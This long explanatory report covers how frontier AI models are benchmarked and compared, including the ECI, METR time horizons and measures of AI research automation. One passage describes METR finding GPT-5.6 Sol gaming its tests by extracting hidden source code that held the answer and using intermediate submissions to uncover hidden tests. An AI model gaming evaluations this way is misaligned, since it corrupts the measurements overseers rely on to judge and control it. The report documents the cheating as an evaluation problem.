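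But Epoch AI had changed the problems in the meantime. In January 2026 it found one mistake in its grading program and another in the wording of a problem, according to *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)*. In May it reported in *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of all FrontierMath problems. Version 2, released on 12 June, dealt with errors in 42% of them. Of the 50 original Tier 4 problems, Epoch AI corrected 12 and removed 7.

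Corrections can't explain most of the rise. A score of 5% on 50 problems is two or three correct answers. If the 2025 model had three, kept them all, and would also have solved all 12 corrected problems, its score would have been 15 out of 43, or 35%. The true effect was probably much smaller. Digital Applied's *FrontierMath v2* (2026) found that scores rose for all models after the correction, while their ranking stayed broadly the same.

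The small number of problems matters more for comparisons between leading models. Two of the 43 problems are public, which leaves 41 for the official test. Each is worth 2.4 percentage points. Astra's 97.6% is 40 out of 41. OpenAI's table gives 87.8% for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1, which is 36 out of 41, four fewer than Astra.

OpenAI paid to develop the FrontierMath benchmark and has exclusive access to some of its problems. Neither fact was public until December 2024, when OpenAI announced that its o3 model had scored just over 25%, while other leading models scored less than 2%. A contractor then complained that mathematicians who had written problems did not know about the funding (Fortune, 2025). Epoch AI now discloses the arrangement on the benchmark's page.

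Early access could help a developer even without cheating, by showing it what kinds of problem to practise. Anthropic's models reached 87.8% without the access OpenAI had, so a high score doesn't require it, but it could still account for part of the four-problem gap.

### SWE-bench Verified and Pro

SWE-bench Verified tests whether a model can repair software. Each of its 500 tasks comes from a real problem report in one of 12 open-source Python projects. The model receives the report and the code as it was before the repair, and writes a change. A program then runs two sets of hidden tests, one to check that the change fixes the problem and the other to check that it doesn't break anything else.

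OpenAI created the Verified set in 2024 by having three software engineers review each of 1,699 tasks from the original SWE-bench and discarding the bad ones. Epoch AI at first considered its error rate relatively low. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes an audit of 138 tasks that o3 had failed to solve consistently in 64 runs. At least six engineers examined each task, and they found serious faults in 59.4% of the 138.

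In many cases the hidden tests required details that a programmer could not have known. In one task, the tests tried to load a function called "get_annotation", a name that does not appear in the problem report. A model could write a good repair and fail because it had chosen another name. Other tests checked for repairs to problems that were not in the report.

OpenAI also found contamination in every model it examined. It asked GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash to recall tasks from the benchmark, and each reproduced some of the original text or repairs. Given only a task's ID, Gemini reproduced the problem report and the repair, down to the line numbers. The benchmark's projects are public and AI developers train on public code, so contamination could happen without any intent to cheat.

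Unfair tests lower scores, while memorization raises them. The 59.4% comes to 82 faulty tasks, so a model that solved all the others and none of these would score (500 − 82) / 500, or 83.6%. A co-creator of SWE-bench put the top score at 93.9%, in a comment on the Hacker News thread *SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities*. A model with that score must have passed at least 51 of the faulty tasks, even though OpenAI judged such tasks extremely difficult or impossible. Some may be lucky guesses, but memorization is a likelier explanation for so many.

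The co-creator of SWE-bench Verified called the benchmark saturated and said that developers scoring below 93.9% still had room to improve. That is a weak defence, because scores could improve through models remembering more answers. Epoch AI now rates the benchmark "Flawed". Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* also notes that Epoch AI runs only 484 of the 500 tasks and significantly upgraded its harness in February 2026, so its scores from before and after that month are not directly comparable.

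OpenAI recommended a newer benchmark, SWE-Bench Pro, as a replacement, but then found that it had similar problems. The best pass rate on its 731 public tasks had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* describes how OpenAI had AI agents and engineers re-examine 286 suspicious tasks. The agents and a researcher classed 200 as broken, and the engineers classed 249. OpenAI estimated that about 30% of all the tasks were broken and withdrew its recommendation. Some tests were too strict, and others were so lax that an incomplete repair could pass. The 57-point rise therefore shows that models got better at passing these tests, but it doesn't measure how much better they got at programming.

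Neither benchmark has the usual kind of human score, but every task has a repair that the project's own programmers accepted. METR (2026) applied the same standard to AI repairs. It paid four current maintainers from three of the projects to review repairs that had passed the automatic tests, and the maintainers would not have accepted many of these into the real software. The sample covered only 95 of the 500 tasks, but it suggests that passing the tests is weaker evidence of an acceptable repair than it appears.

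### OSWorld 2.0

*OSWorld 2.0* (XLANG Lab, 2026) tests whether a model can use a computer to complete 108 long office tasks. In one, the model files an expense claim by reading the instructions, finding receipts in an email account, matching them with bank records, and dealing with a new message that arrives halfway through. The median task takes a skilled person about 1.6 hours. Two people completed every task during its preparation, so people can do them, but the human comparison is again a time rather than a percentage.

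The benchmark has two scores. Each task has about 27 checkpoints on average, and the partial score gives credit for each one that the final result satisfies. The binary score is the percentage of tasks with full marks. If a model gets 100%, 80% and 30% on three tasks, its partial score is 70% and its binary score is 33%.

In June 2026 Claude Opus 4.8 led with a binary score of 20.6%. Its partial score in the same run was 54.8%. In September, less than three months later, OpenAI announced 72.6% for Astra, which is a partial score. The improvement is probably nearer to 18 points, the difference between the two partial scores, than to the 52 points between Astra's partial score and Opus 4.8's binary score.

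Even the 18 points are approximate, because the tasks also differ. XLANG Lab used all 108, while OpenAI used a later release and only the tasks that work without internet access. *RSIAgent* (2026), which uses the same subset, gives its size as 82 tasks. Astra's partial score doesn't determine its binary score, which could be anywhere from 0% to 72.6%, depending on how many tasks Astra finished completely.

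The choice of score can also change the ranking. GPT-5.5 was slightly ahead of Claude Opus 4.7 by partial score, 49.5% to 48.9%, but well behind by binary score, 13.0% to 18.2%. The two models made about the same progress on the average task, but Opus 4.7 finished more tasks. *Qwen-CUA* (2026) reports both scores for a model from Alibaba's Qwen family, 21.2% binary and 53.3% partial, and it would help if other developers did the same. The binary score is more useful to an employer who wants to hand over a whole job. The partial score is better for spotting early progress, when almost every binary score is near zero.

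Small choices in the test setup also changed the scores. Opus 4.7 scored 13.9% when it could take one action at a time and 18.2% when it could send several together. *RSIAgent* counted one task as zero after it failed to start properly, which may have lowered the score by up to 1.2 points. OpenAI's table puts Astra only 2.4 points ahead of Claude Opus 5, equal to two tasks out of 82.

The original OSWorld needed replacing because the leading models had nearly saturated it but were not close to mastering the work it was supposed to represent. They had reached about 80% on its tasks, which take a person about two minutes. On the new tasks, the same models scored at most 20.6%, and none of the models that XLANG Lab plotted by task length completed any task that takes a person longer than 163 minutes.

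### Company-run and independent results

Companies usually publish the first scores for a new model, and those scores can change. *OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra's evaluation metrics* (Forlini, 2026) compared archived copies of OpenAI's announcement from the day of Astra's release and the day after. Fable 5.1's score on FrontierMath Tier 4 went from 87.8% (36 of 41 problems) to 78% (32) and then to 83% (34), and the page now gives 87.8% again. Astra's rate on an internal test of hallucination, the tendency to make things up, went from 4.2% to 2% and back.

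OpenAI told Forlini that results vary by a few points depending on the exact version, the harness and the run, and that it had made corrections to give its best estimates. Some of the changes helped Anthropic. Vincent Sunn Chen, who works on evaluation at Snorkel AI, also thought late revisions were normal. But two Stanford researchers, Anka Reuel and Mike Hardy, pointed to "benchmaxxing", the industry's term for rerunning tests under different conditions to get a higher number.

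OpenAI describes a mild form of this in its notes, where it says that the scores are "the maximum at any effort". A draft that journalists received before the launch gave Astra 98.6% on ARC-AGI-3, which matches ARC Prize's result at maximum effort. The published figure matches ARC Prize's result at high effort. Choosing the best of six runs gained 1.3 points here and could gain much more on a noisier test, so a tracker should record the whole range of scores where it is available.

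Astra looked less impressive in independent tests. The testing firm Artificial Analysis found that Astra scored no better than Sol on its combined index of many benchmarks. TNW reported that Astra scored 67 on the firm's coding index, while Fable 5.1 led with 70. OpenAI's table includes the coding index but has a dash in place of Fable 5.1's score, perhaps only because the result came too late. The table shows Astra (67.0) slightly behind two other Claude models, Fable 5 (67.2) and Opus 5 (68.1), but not the larger gap to Fable 5.1.

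Company and independent testers can also find the same direction of change but report very different rates. On OpenAI's internal test, the hallucination rate fell from 12.2% for Sol to 4.2% for Astra. On Artificial Analysis's test, it fell from 92% to 51%. The tests measure different things, and OpenAI's technical documentation doesn't state how many questions its test contains, as Reuel and Hardy complained. Both results support the claim that Astra makes things up less often than Sol, but neither gives the rate a user should expect in practice.

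Two cases from 2025 are more serious because the tested system was in doubt. In April, Meta promoted Llama 4 by citing its high position on LMArena, a public leaderboard where people vote between pairs of anonymous answers. The version on the leaderboard was experimental and tuned for conversation. Meta denied artificially boosting its scores, but BusinessGhana reported that it had admitted this version differed from the one available to developers. Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, later said the company had "fudged" the results.

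The other case is o3. Independent testers gave the released model a lower score on FrontierMath than the 25% OpenAI had announced. The difference may be partly due to the task sets, since the November 2024 version of FrontierMath had 180 problems and the February 2025 version had 290. The harness and the amount of computing may also have differed. A tracker who had recorded 25% as the released model's score would have overrated it.

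An independent result for the released version should therefore replace the company's figure once it appears, but the old figure should stay on file. Until then, it is reasonable to treat the company's score as the best the system can do under favourable conditions. A score that a company reports for a rival's model needs more caution. OpenAI says it ran the Claude models itself on a health benchmark, and that on OSWorld 2.0 it used the official settings for them instead of Anthropic's modified tasks and grading. These choices are defensible, but they mean the two companies' tables can give different scores for the same model.

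### Easy scoring and new tasks

A common objection is that benchmarks measure what is easy to score, and this is partly true of all four here. FrontierMath has a program check the answer and does not grade the proof, SWE-bench relies on automatic tests, and the games in ARC-AGI-3 have fixed rules and clear goals. OSWorld 2.0 uses realistic work, but nearly nine-tenths of its score comes from automatic checks. Much valuable work, such as choosing a research question or managing people, has no such check.

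The way developers train models strengthens the objection. Reinforcement learning, like benchmarking, needs tasks with a clear score. The ARC Prize Foundation argues that today's reasoning models can automate a field if they have enough knowledge of it and exact feedback on whether an answer is correct. If this is right, models improve fastest at what benchmarks can measure, and benchmark scores exaggerate their progress on everything else.

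Testing models on tasks made after their training partly answers the objection, because a model can't have memorised those tasks. OpenAI did this with ExploitBench, a test of turning known software flaws into working attacks. On the original version, Astra scored 100% and Sol 78.5%. On a new version, with flaws from the previous three months, Astra scored 39.0% and Sol 5.5%. The steep drop for both models suggests that the original overstated their ability, though the new tasks may be harder. Astra still scored far higher than Sol, so its advantage did not depend on remembering old flaws. The size of that advantage is less certain, because OpenAI briefly listed 11.5% for Sol, from an effort setting that customers can't buy. Using that score would cut Astra's lead from a factor of seven to a little over three.

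High scores on new tasks in a familiar format are weaker evidence than they seem, because a developer can have a model invent thousands of similar tasks, solve them, check the solutions and train on the successful ones. The ARC Prize Foundation believes that something like this happened with its two earlier benchmarks, by accident or on purpose. When it tested Google's Gemini 3 on the second benchmark, the model's reasoning used the benchmark's usual colour code, in which 3 means green, although the prompt had not mentioned that code. To guard against this kind of training, the foundation made the private games in ARC-AGI-3 very different from the public ones.

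Fresh tasks also don't solve the scoring problem, because new tasks that are scored automatically still cover only work that can be scored that way. METR's use of maintainers addresses the problem more directly, because an experienced programmer can reject a change that passes every test but would make the software harder to maintain. Such reviews are slow and expensive, and four maintainers could cover only a fifth of one benchmark. Where reviews exist, a tracker should record their results next to the automatic scores for the same tasks.

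## Comparing developers over time

Benchmarks such as FrontierMath Tier 4 quickly become too easy, and a test that old models fail and new ones pass easily cannot show how fast developers are progressing. Comparing a model from 2023 with one from 2026 requires a scale that stays useful for longer than individual tests do. Two widely used scales are the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines scores from many benchmarks into one number, and METR's time horizon, which rates a model by the length of the tasks it can complete.

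### The Epoch Capabilities Index

Schools face a similar problem when pupils sit different exams. Item response theory, a statistical method from educational testing, deals with it by estimating the difficulty of each exam and the ability of each pupil at the same time. Epoch AI applies the method to AI models and benchmarks, using 41 benchmarks in June 2026 according to Epoch AI's *Overview*. The formula is:

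expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−α × (C − D)))

C is the model's capability, or ECI. D is the benchmark's difficulty, and α is its slope, which determines how fast scores rise with capability. A model scores 50% on average when its capability equals the benchmark's difficulty, and its average score rises as its capability increases further.

Epoch AI illustrates the slope with two benchmarks of the same difficulty, 145.4. WeirdML, a set of unusual machine-learning problems, has a slope of 0.08, so a model must gain about 35 ECI points to go from 20% to 80%. ARC-AGI, the first puzzle set in the series that led to ARC-AGI-3, has a slope of 0.21, so the same improvement takes 13 points. At GPT-6 Astra's ECI of 167, the formula predicts 99% on ARC-AGI and 85% on WeirdML. A model with an ECI ten points higher would gain one percentage point on ARC-AGI and almost eight on WeirdML, so WeirdML would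 still help distinguish the two models.

Most models have taken only some of the tests, but two models with no test in common can be compared through a third. Suppose an old model scores 50% on an easy test and a new model scores 50% on a hard one, and neither has taken the other's test. A third model scores 88% on the easy test and 12% on the hard one. If both slopes are 0.1, the formula puts this model 20 points above the easy test and 20 points below the hard one, so the new model is 40 points above the old one. If the third model had memorised some answers and scored 95% on the easy test, the estimated gap would be 49 points, even though the old and new models had not changed.

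Epoch AI fits all the capabilities, difficulties and slopes together, so one bad score usually distorts the results less than in this example. The fit produces a range of plausible values for each model, and Epoch publishes the average with a 90% interval. It includes a model only if at least four of the model's scores lie between 10% and 90%. It sets the scale by fixing Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150.

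The table gives Epoch's scores for four of the models that have held the record. Others held it in between.

| Model | Release | ECI | Points per year since the previous row |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 125.8 | |
| o1 | December 2024 | 142.3 | about 9 |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 150 | about 12 |
| GPT-6 Astra | September 2026 | 167 | about 16 |

Epoch's trend line for the best score since September 2024 rises by 14 points a year.

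Epoch AI refits the whole ECI as new results arrive, so a model's score can change after publication even if nobody has retested the model. A tracker should therefore compare only scores from the same edition of the index. Anthropic has its own version, with hundreds of mostly internal benchmarks, and hugobowne warns in *Epoch AI* that its scores are not directly comparable with the public ones.

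Saturation makes the scores of the best models less certain. *A benchmark is a sensor*, a post on the forum LessWrong, estimates the effect with a deliberately simple model. A score of 50% on FrontierMath Tier 4 fixes a model's ECI to within about 0.75 points, but a score of 95% fixes it only to within about 4. Epoch combines many tests, so its uncertainty should be smaller, but it needs a steady supply of harder tests to keep it small.

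The index also assumes that models differ mainly in how capable they are, and much less in what they are good at. *A four axis Bayesian Epoch Capabilities Index* shows that this assumption fails for people. Most people do almost perfectly on ARC-AGI but little better than chance on GPQA, a test of advanced science questions, while many models show the opposite pattern, so no single ordering fits both tests. This is a serious limitation for anyone who defines AGI by a system's weakest ability, because a system can have a high ECI despite a bad weakness.

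Google DeepMind paid for the research paper behind the index, and some of its staff helped write it. Epoch AI owns the index and publishes the code, so outsiders can check whether the method favours anyone.

### METR's time horizon

METR's measure has a more intuitive unit. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) defines a model's 50% time horizon as the time people typically take to do tasks that the model has a 50% chance of completing. A model with a two-hour horizon usually finishes such tasks in much less than two hours.

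METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes the calculation:

1. Skilled professionals attempt the tasks, which are mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cyber-security. METR averages the times of those who succeed, using the geometric mean. Where it has no reliable times, it uses estimates.
2. The AI model attempts each task six times.
3. METR fits an S-shaped curve to the results, predicting the model's chance of success from the logarithm of the human time.
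4. The 50% and 80% horizons are the task lengths at which the curve crosses those success rates.

Because the curve uses the logarithm of task length, each doubling of that length reduces the model's odds of success by the same factor. Claude Opus 4.5 had a 50% horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes and an 80% horizon of 27 minutes, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours*. The odds fall from 4:1 to 1:1 over the roughly 3.4 doublings between 27 minutes and 4 hours 49 minutes, so each doubling divides them by about 1.5. On this curve, Opus 4.5 has a 71% chance of completing a one-hour task and a 39% chance of completing a ten-hour one. An employer who needed reliable work would care more about the 80% horizon than the 50% one.

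The values up to Opus 4.5 in the next table come from the larger task set that METR (2026) introduced in January. In March, METR corrected a fitting mistake that had raised recent models' values by up to about a fifth, so the January values in the later rows are probably a little high. The value for Opus 4.6 comes from *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026).

| Model | Release | 50% time horizon | 95% interval |
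|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 3.5 minutes | 1.6–6.9 minutes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 60 minutes | 32–106 minutes |
| o3 | April 2025 | 2.0 hours | 1.2–3.4 hours |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3.6 hours | 2.0–8.0 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 5.3 hours | 2.8–12.2 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | about 12 hours | 5–66 hours |
| Claude Mythos Preview (early version) | 2026 | at least 16 hours | beyond the reliable range |

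The horizon has grown roughly exponentially, but the estimated speed depends on the starting year and the choice of tasks. METR's January figures show both effects:

| Models released | Doubling time, original 170 tasks | Doubling time, new 228 tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Since 2019 | 196 days | 196 days, with old estimates for the earliest models |
| Since 2023 | 165 days | 131 days |
| Since 2024 | 109 days | 89 days |

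A horizon that doubles every 196 days grows 3.6-fold in a year, while one that doubles every 89 days grows 17-fold. One-year extrapolations from the same organisation's data could therefore differ by a factor of almost five. More recent accounts give a doubling time of about four months, or an eightfold rise a year. The new tasks also raised GPT-5's horizon by 55% and lowered that of one version of GPT-4 by 57%, although neither model had changed.

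### Time horizons above 16 hours

METR considers any time horizon above 16 hours unreliable, because its tasks are too short. Only 31 of its 228 tasks take a person eight hours or more, and METR had timed people on just five of those. METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) already described the enlarged task set as nearly saturated.

OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol exposed another problem. When METR (2026) tested it in June, Sol cheated more often than any public model METR had tested in the same harness. In one task it extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer. In others it used its intermediate submissions to find out what the hidden tests were. Its time horizon depends almost entirely on how METR scores these attempts:

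| Treatment of cheating | 50% time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count it as failure (METR's usual rule) | 11.3 hours | 5–40 hours |
| Leave out the attempts | 71 hours | 13–11,400 hours |
| Count it as success | over 270 hours | |

The upper end of the middle interval is more than five years of full-time work. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* points out that Sol is about level with Opus 4.6 and behind Mythos under the usual rule. If cheating counts as success, Sol is far ahead of both. METR judged that none of the three numbers was a robust measurement. It concluded from other benchmark scores and the long-term trend that Sol was not significantly beyond the best existing models. OpenAI had to approve the post before publication, though METR says the review did not change its conclusions.

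METR's 20 November update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), is its latest and added much longer tasks and some that require judgement. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), some abilities are still improving exponentially, but models are weaker at judgement than at coding. METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff considered none of the evaluations useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. A developer's models could therefore have a very long time horizon on programming tasks and still be unable to choose a worthwhile research project.

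### What a time horizon measures

Critics have questioned both METR's statistics and the realism of its tasks. The statistical doubts affect the individual horizons more than the rate of growth. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, redid the calculation to allow for uncertainty in the human times. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation. But counting failed human attempts raised the horizons by 28–47%, and a systematic error as large as the typical difference between testers could raise or lower them by a factor of 2.3. ErnestScribbler could not check whether METR had given harder tasks to stronger testers, which might affect the doubling time too.

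*On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) questions whether equal multiples of human time are equal steps for an AI system. Fithian found that tasks taking people 30 minutes were hardly more difficult for AI models than tasks taking two minutes, but that difficulty rose steadily outside that range. Going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours. This makes the rise between GPT-4 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet less impressive than it looks on METR's chart, and the later rise more impressive.

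The tasks' lack of realism is harder to fix. In *Against the METR graph*, Witkin objects that the tasks are contrived and that the human times come from a small, biased sample. METR concedes much of this. It says its tasks are cleaner than most real work, and it compares its human testers to new employees who don't know the project.

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) provides a comparison with real work. In October, the company estimated that its agents completed 46% of its own research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and 35% of those that would take four to eight. These figures put the agents' 50% horizon at no more than a few hours, well below the 12 hours that METR had measured for Opus 4.6 eight months earlier. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam uses OpenAI's data to argue that METR's chart and the forecasts based on it badly overstate what AI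 can do in practice.

Naam is probably right about the level. The comparison does less to weaken the claim of rapid growth, because OpenAI's success rates in March had been only 23% and 13%. He replies that at 80% reliability OpenAI's horizon grew much more slowly between June and October than extrapolations of METR's chart predicted, but that is only four months of data from one company. A tracker can use METR's horizons to compare models on similar tasks, but shouldn't treat them as the length of the jobs a company could hand over to a machine.

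### Converting a gap into months

A gap in ECI means little to most readers, but a tracker can convert it into time by dividing it by how much the best score rises each year. If one developer's best model is 2 points ahead of another's and the best score rises by 14 points a year, the lead is 2 / 14 × 12 ≈ 1.7 months.

Both scores are uncertain, though, and the gap between them is more uncertain than either score. If each score has a 90% interval of ±2 points and the errors are independent, the 90% interval for the gap is ±√(2² + 2²), or ±2.8 points. The table repeats the calculation for other intervals.

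| 90% interval of each score | 90% interval of the 2-point gap | Lead in months | Chance that the apparent leader is really ahead |
|---|---|---|---|
| ±1 point | 0.6 to 3.4 points | 0.5 to 2.9 | 99% |
| ±2 points | −0.8 to 4.8 points | −0.7 to 4.1 | 88% |
| ±4 points | −3.7 to 7.7 points | −3.1 to 6.6 | 72% |

With intervals of ±2, the apparent leader is probably ahead, but "1.7 months" is far more precise than the data justify. The true uncertainty may be smaller if both models were evaluated on the same tests, because any error in estimating the difficulty of those tests affects both scores and largely cancels out.

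Time horizons are even less suited to measuring small leads. When Epoch AI launched the index, a gain of 5 points corresponded roughly to a doubling of METR's time horizon. At 14 points a year, that implies a doubling every 4.3 months, close to recent estimates. By the same conversion, a 2-point lead would mean a horizon about 32% longer. METR could easily miss a difference that small, since the upper end of the 95% interval for GPT-5's horizon is four times the lower end.

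In *General capability*, Lewis (2026) rejects the idea of measuring AI progress in points. He argues that a thermometer works because one degree is always the same amount of heat, and that nobody has a scale like that for AI capability. Test scores can show which of two models is better, but not by how much. Epoch AI describes its scale as linear but acknowledges that the things people care about may not increase in proportion to it.

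A tracker can avoid part of this problem by looking up when the leading developers first reached the trailing model's score. If they reached it in March and the trailing model came out in July, that model was four months behind. This requires only the order of the scores and the release dates, so it doesn't matter whether every point represents the same improvement.

### Lead changes and release dates

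The top place changed 17 times between February 2024 and June 2026, and the median lead lasted seven weeks. The frontier rises by about 1.9 ECI points in seven weeks, which is close to the gap in the worked example, so measurement error can hide a typical lead or create a false one.

Many of these changes probably reflect release schedules more than progress. Two developers could improve at the same rate, 14 points a year, and each release a model every six months, one in January and July and the other in April and October. Each release would be 7 points better than the same developer's previous one and 3.5 points better than its rival's latest. The lead would change every three months, and each new leader would seem to be three months ahead, even though the two developers' internal work was always at the same level.

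To reduce this distortion, a tracker can draw a trend line through each developer's releases and compare the lines on the same date. In the example, the two lines would coincide. Real developers release models at irregular intervals, so the method needs several releases from each, and it doesn't work well for a young company with only one or two.

Unreleased models also distort these comparisons. METR studied Anthropic's progress on the company's own version of the index and found that capabilities had improved 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before. Anthropic had earlier reported a factor of 1.7. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) explains that METR's figure was higher because it included models that Anthropic had not yet released.

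Testers also add delays. METR needs at least one to two weeks to measure a model, and it skips some models. In August 2026 it had no time horizons for Claude Opus 4.7, Grok 4.3 or GPT-5.5. A developer's absence from METR's chart is therefore not evidence that its models are weak.

### Open-weight and Chinese models

Open-weight models, the best of which now come from Chinese developers, trail the best closed models by about four months overall, or a little under 5 ECI points at the current rate of progress. Estimates for cyber-security tasks range from four to seven months. Epoch AI got its estimate of six to seven months by finding when closed models first matched the score of Zhipu's GLM-5.3, so Lewis's objection does little to weaken it.

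The overall lag may be larger than estimated. Epoch AI sees some evidence that developers of open-weight models optimise for benchmarks more aggressively than others do, which would raise their scores without an equal gain in ability. The lag also grows between releases. If a Chinese developer releases a model four months behind the frontier and nothing better for another three months, it is seven months behind by then. An average over the whole period is a fairer measure than the lag on release day, when the lag is smallest.

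Open-weight models and Chinese models are also different categories. If a Chinese company kept its strongest model closed, that model would not appear in the open-weight figure, and Mistral's open-weight models are French. Comparing countries requires including every model from each country, whether or not its parameters are public.

### Where rankings disagree

Which developer leads depends partly on the index. GPT-6 Astra set the record on Epoch's index in September 2026, but it tied for first with Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 in the 7 September edition of Artificial Analysis's index, with 53 points each. By the end of the month, Claude Opus 5.5 led Artificial Analysis's index with 58.

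Release dates explain part of this disagreement. Anthropic released Opus 5.5 almost three weeks after Astra, so Opus 5.5 could lead at the end of September even if Astra was the best model at the start. Astra's tie with Fable 5.1 is better evidence of a real difference between the indexes, which use different tests and combine them differently. Astra was ahead on FrontierMath and Fable 5.1 on coding, so their order could depend on how much weight an index gives each subject.

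Epoch AI also publishes separate scores for mathematics, software engineering and cyber-security. A model that scored 160 in mathematics but 155 on the general index would be better at mathematics than its overall ability suggests. Epoch acknowledges that a highly specialised model can get a low general score despite being very capable in its own field.

If a developer leads on several indexes by more than the uncertainty of the scores, a tracker can reasonably call it the leader. In September 2026, a tracker would have been safer recording OpenAI and Anthropic as tied, with the date and the edition of each index beside the scores.

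## Measuring how much of AI research is done by AI

OpenAI and Anthropic may have been level in September 2026, but one could still pull ahead if its models became much better at AI research. Both companies use their models to write code, run experiments and look for ways to improve the next model. If this research automation speeds up one developer more than its rivals, a lead of a few weeks could grow to many months.

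### How automation could widen a lead

Suppose a developer is two months ahead and AI makes its research 1.5 times as fast as before. In a year it makes progress that would have taken 18 months at the old pace. A rival whose research hasn't sped up makes 12 months' worth, so the lead grows to eight months. But if AI makes the rival's research 1.4 times as fast, the rival makes 16.8 months' worth and the lead grows only to 3.2 months. Automation that helps all developers equally leaves their ranking unchanged, so a tracker needs comparable estimates of the speedup at several developers.

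The argument that automation will decide who builds AGI first depends on four claims:

1. AI systems can do a large part of the work of improving AI.
2. Their help speeds up the whole project, not just the tasks they take over.
3. Each new model helps enough to make up for the growing difficulty of finding further improvements.
4. The developer keeps most of the benefit, because rivals can't buy an equally useful model or quickly copy its discoveries.

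Most published figures measure only how much work AI does. A developer could automate much of its research and still progress only slightly faster.

### Bottlenecks

If AI speeds up some steps of a project, the remaining steps limit the overall gain. Engineers call this Amdahl's law:

overall speed-up = 1 / ((1 − share) + share / speed-up of that share)

If AI makes 80% of the work ten times faster, that part takes 8% of the project's original time and the rest still takes 20%. The whole project goes 1 / (0.2 + 0.08) ≈ 3.6 times faster. Even if AI did that 80% instantly, the project would go only five times faster.

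| Share of the work that AI speeds up | Overall speed-up if AI is ten times faster | Overall speed-up if AI takes no time at all |
|---|---|---|
| 26% | 1.3 | 1.4 |
| 50% | 1.8 | 2 |
| 80% | 3.6 | 5 |
| 95% | 6.9 | 20 |

The share in the formula is a share of the time the work used to take, not of the code. If writing code took a quarter of the time, a model that writes 80% of the code has taken over only 20% of the work. Doing that part ten times faster would make the whole project about 1.2 times as fast.

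Experiments are a bottleneck because a training run takes as long on the same chips whether a person or a model designed it. Human review is another, and Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that code review became a bottleneck once staff began producing much more code. An engineer who used to review code for one hour a day would need a full eight-hour day to review eight times as much.

Developers can reduce the review bottleneck by having AI do the checking, but then they may miss more errors. Anthropic found that its automated reviewer would have caught about a third of the bugs behind past incidents on its website, which means it would have missed about two-thirds. The company also uses AI to monitor its research agents. Its system flags roughly 100,000 records of their activity each week for further automated review, and people see about 50 of the most serious, according to Mint's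 *AI's role in building AI surging?*

Amdahl's law can also underestimate the gain, because it assumes that the work stays the same. A model that chose better experiments would need fewer of them, and many agents can work at once. But some of the extra work AI does might not bring the next model much closer. In April 2026 Claude made over 800 fixes that an engineer thought would have taken a person four years. Anthropic cites this as an example of work that would not otherwise have happened, so it did not save the company four years of work.

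### Code and staff surveys

The share of code that AI writes is the most widely quoted measure. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) cites a figure of 50% for new code at Google. Anthropic says Claude wrote more than 80% of the code the company added to its main codebase in May 2026, up from the low single digits before February 2025.

The two companies may be counting different things. Anthropic counts lines merged into the shared codebase that it can trace to Claude. Its leaders have also given a figure of 90% or more, which includes scripts and experimental code.

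The typical Anthropic engineer merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. If Claude wrote 80% of that, the remaining 20% would be 1.6 times an engineer's total output in 2024. Engineers are probably not writing more code by hand than they used to, so much of the remainder is likely to be Claude's untraced work or code from other automatic tools. Anthropic acknowledges both possibilities. It also says the eightfold rise almost certainly overstates the productivity gain, because it measures the quantity of code and not its quality.

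In March 2026 Anthropic also polled 130 of its researchers, and the median respondent thought that Claude Mythos Preview let them produce about four times as much as they would have without AI. The company expects the true figure was somewhat lower. METR (2026) objected to an earlier staff survey in Anthropic's February risk report because of its sample size and question framing, among other things, and concluded that the results provided little evidence about the risk from automated research. METR also criticised the report for overlooking the possibility that AI could speed up research substantially before automating all of it.

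### Anthropic's R&D Automation Index

In September 2026 Anthropic introduced a broader measure that covers research as well as programming. It uses a scale from Epoch AI that runs from AL0, where AI plays no part, to AL5, where it works with no human involvement. At AL3 the AI does large portions of a task under close direction. At AL4 it "leads", completing most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises. AL5 would require it to identify a problem, decide what to do about it, and develop, test and deploy a solution.

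Anthropic rated 26% of its AI research and development at AL4 in August and none at AL5. More than 90% was at AL3 or above, so about two-thirds was at AL3, where people still direct the AI closely. The AL4 share had risen very quickly, from under 1% in February according to Mint, or from 1% in March according to The Business Times' *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work*.

The index's accuracy depends on ratings that Anthropic's own models made from Slack messages and other internal documents. If researchers settled an important decision in conversation, the written record might overstate Claude's part. The line between close direction and supervision is also a matter of judgement, and drawing it slightly differently could move a lot of work from AL3 to AL4. The index also doesn't measure speed. If Claude did its 26% of the work ten times faster and the rest did not speed up,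 the whole would go only 1.3 times faster.

### Tests of research skill

Anthropic tests each model it releases by giving it code that trains a small AI system and asking it to make the code run faster while still passing a set of checks. Claude Opus 4 made the code about 3 times as fast in May 2025, and Mythos Preview made it about 52 times as fast in April 2026. A skilled person would need four to eight hours to make it 4 times as fast.

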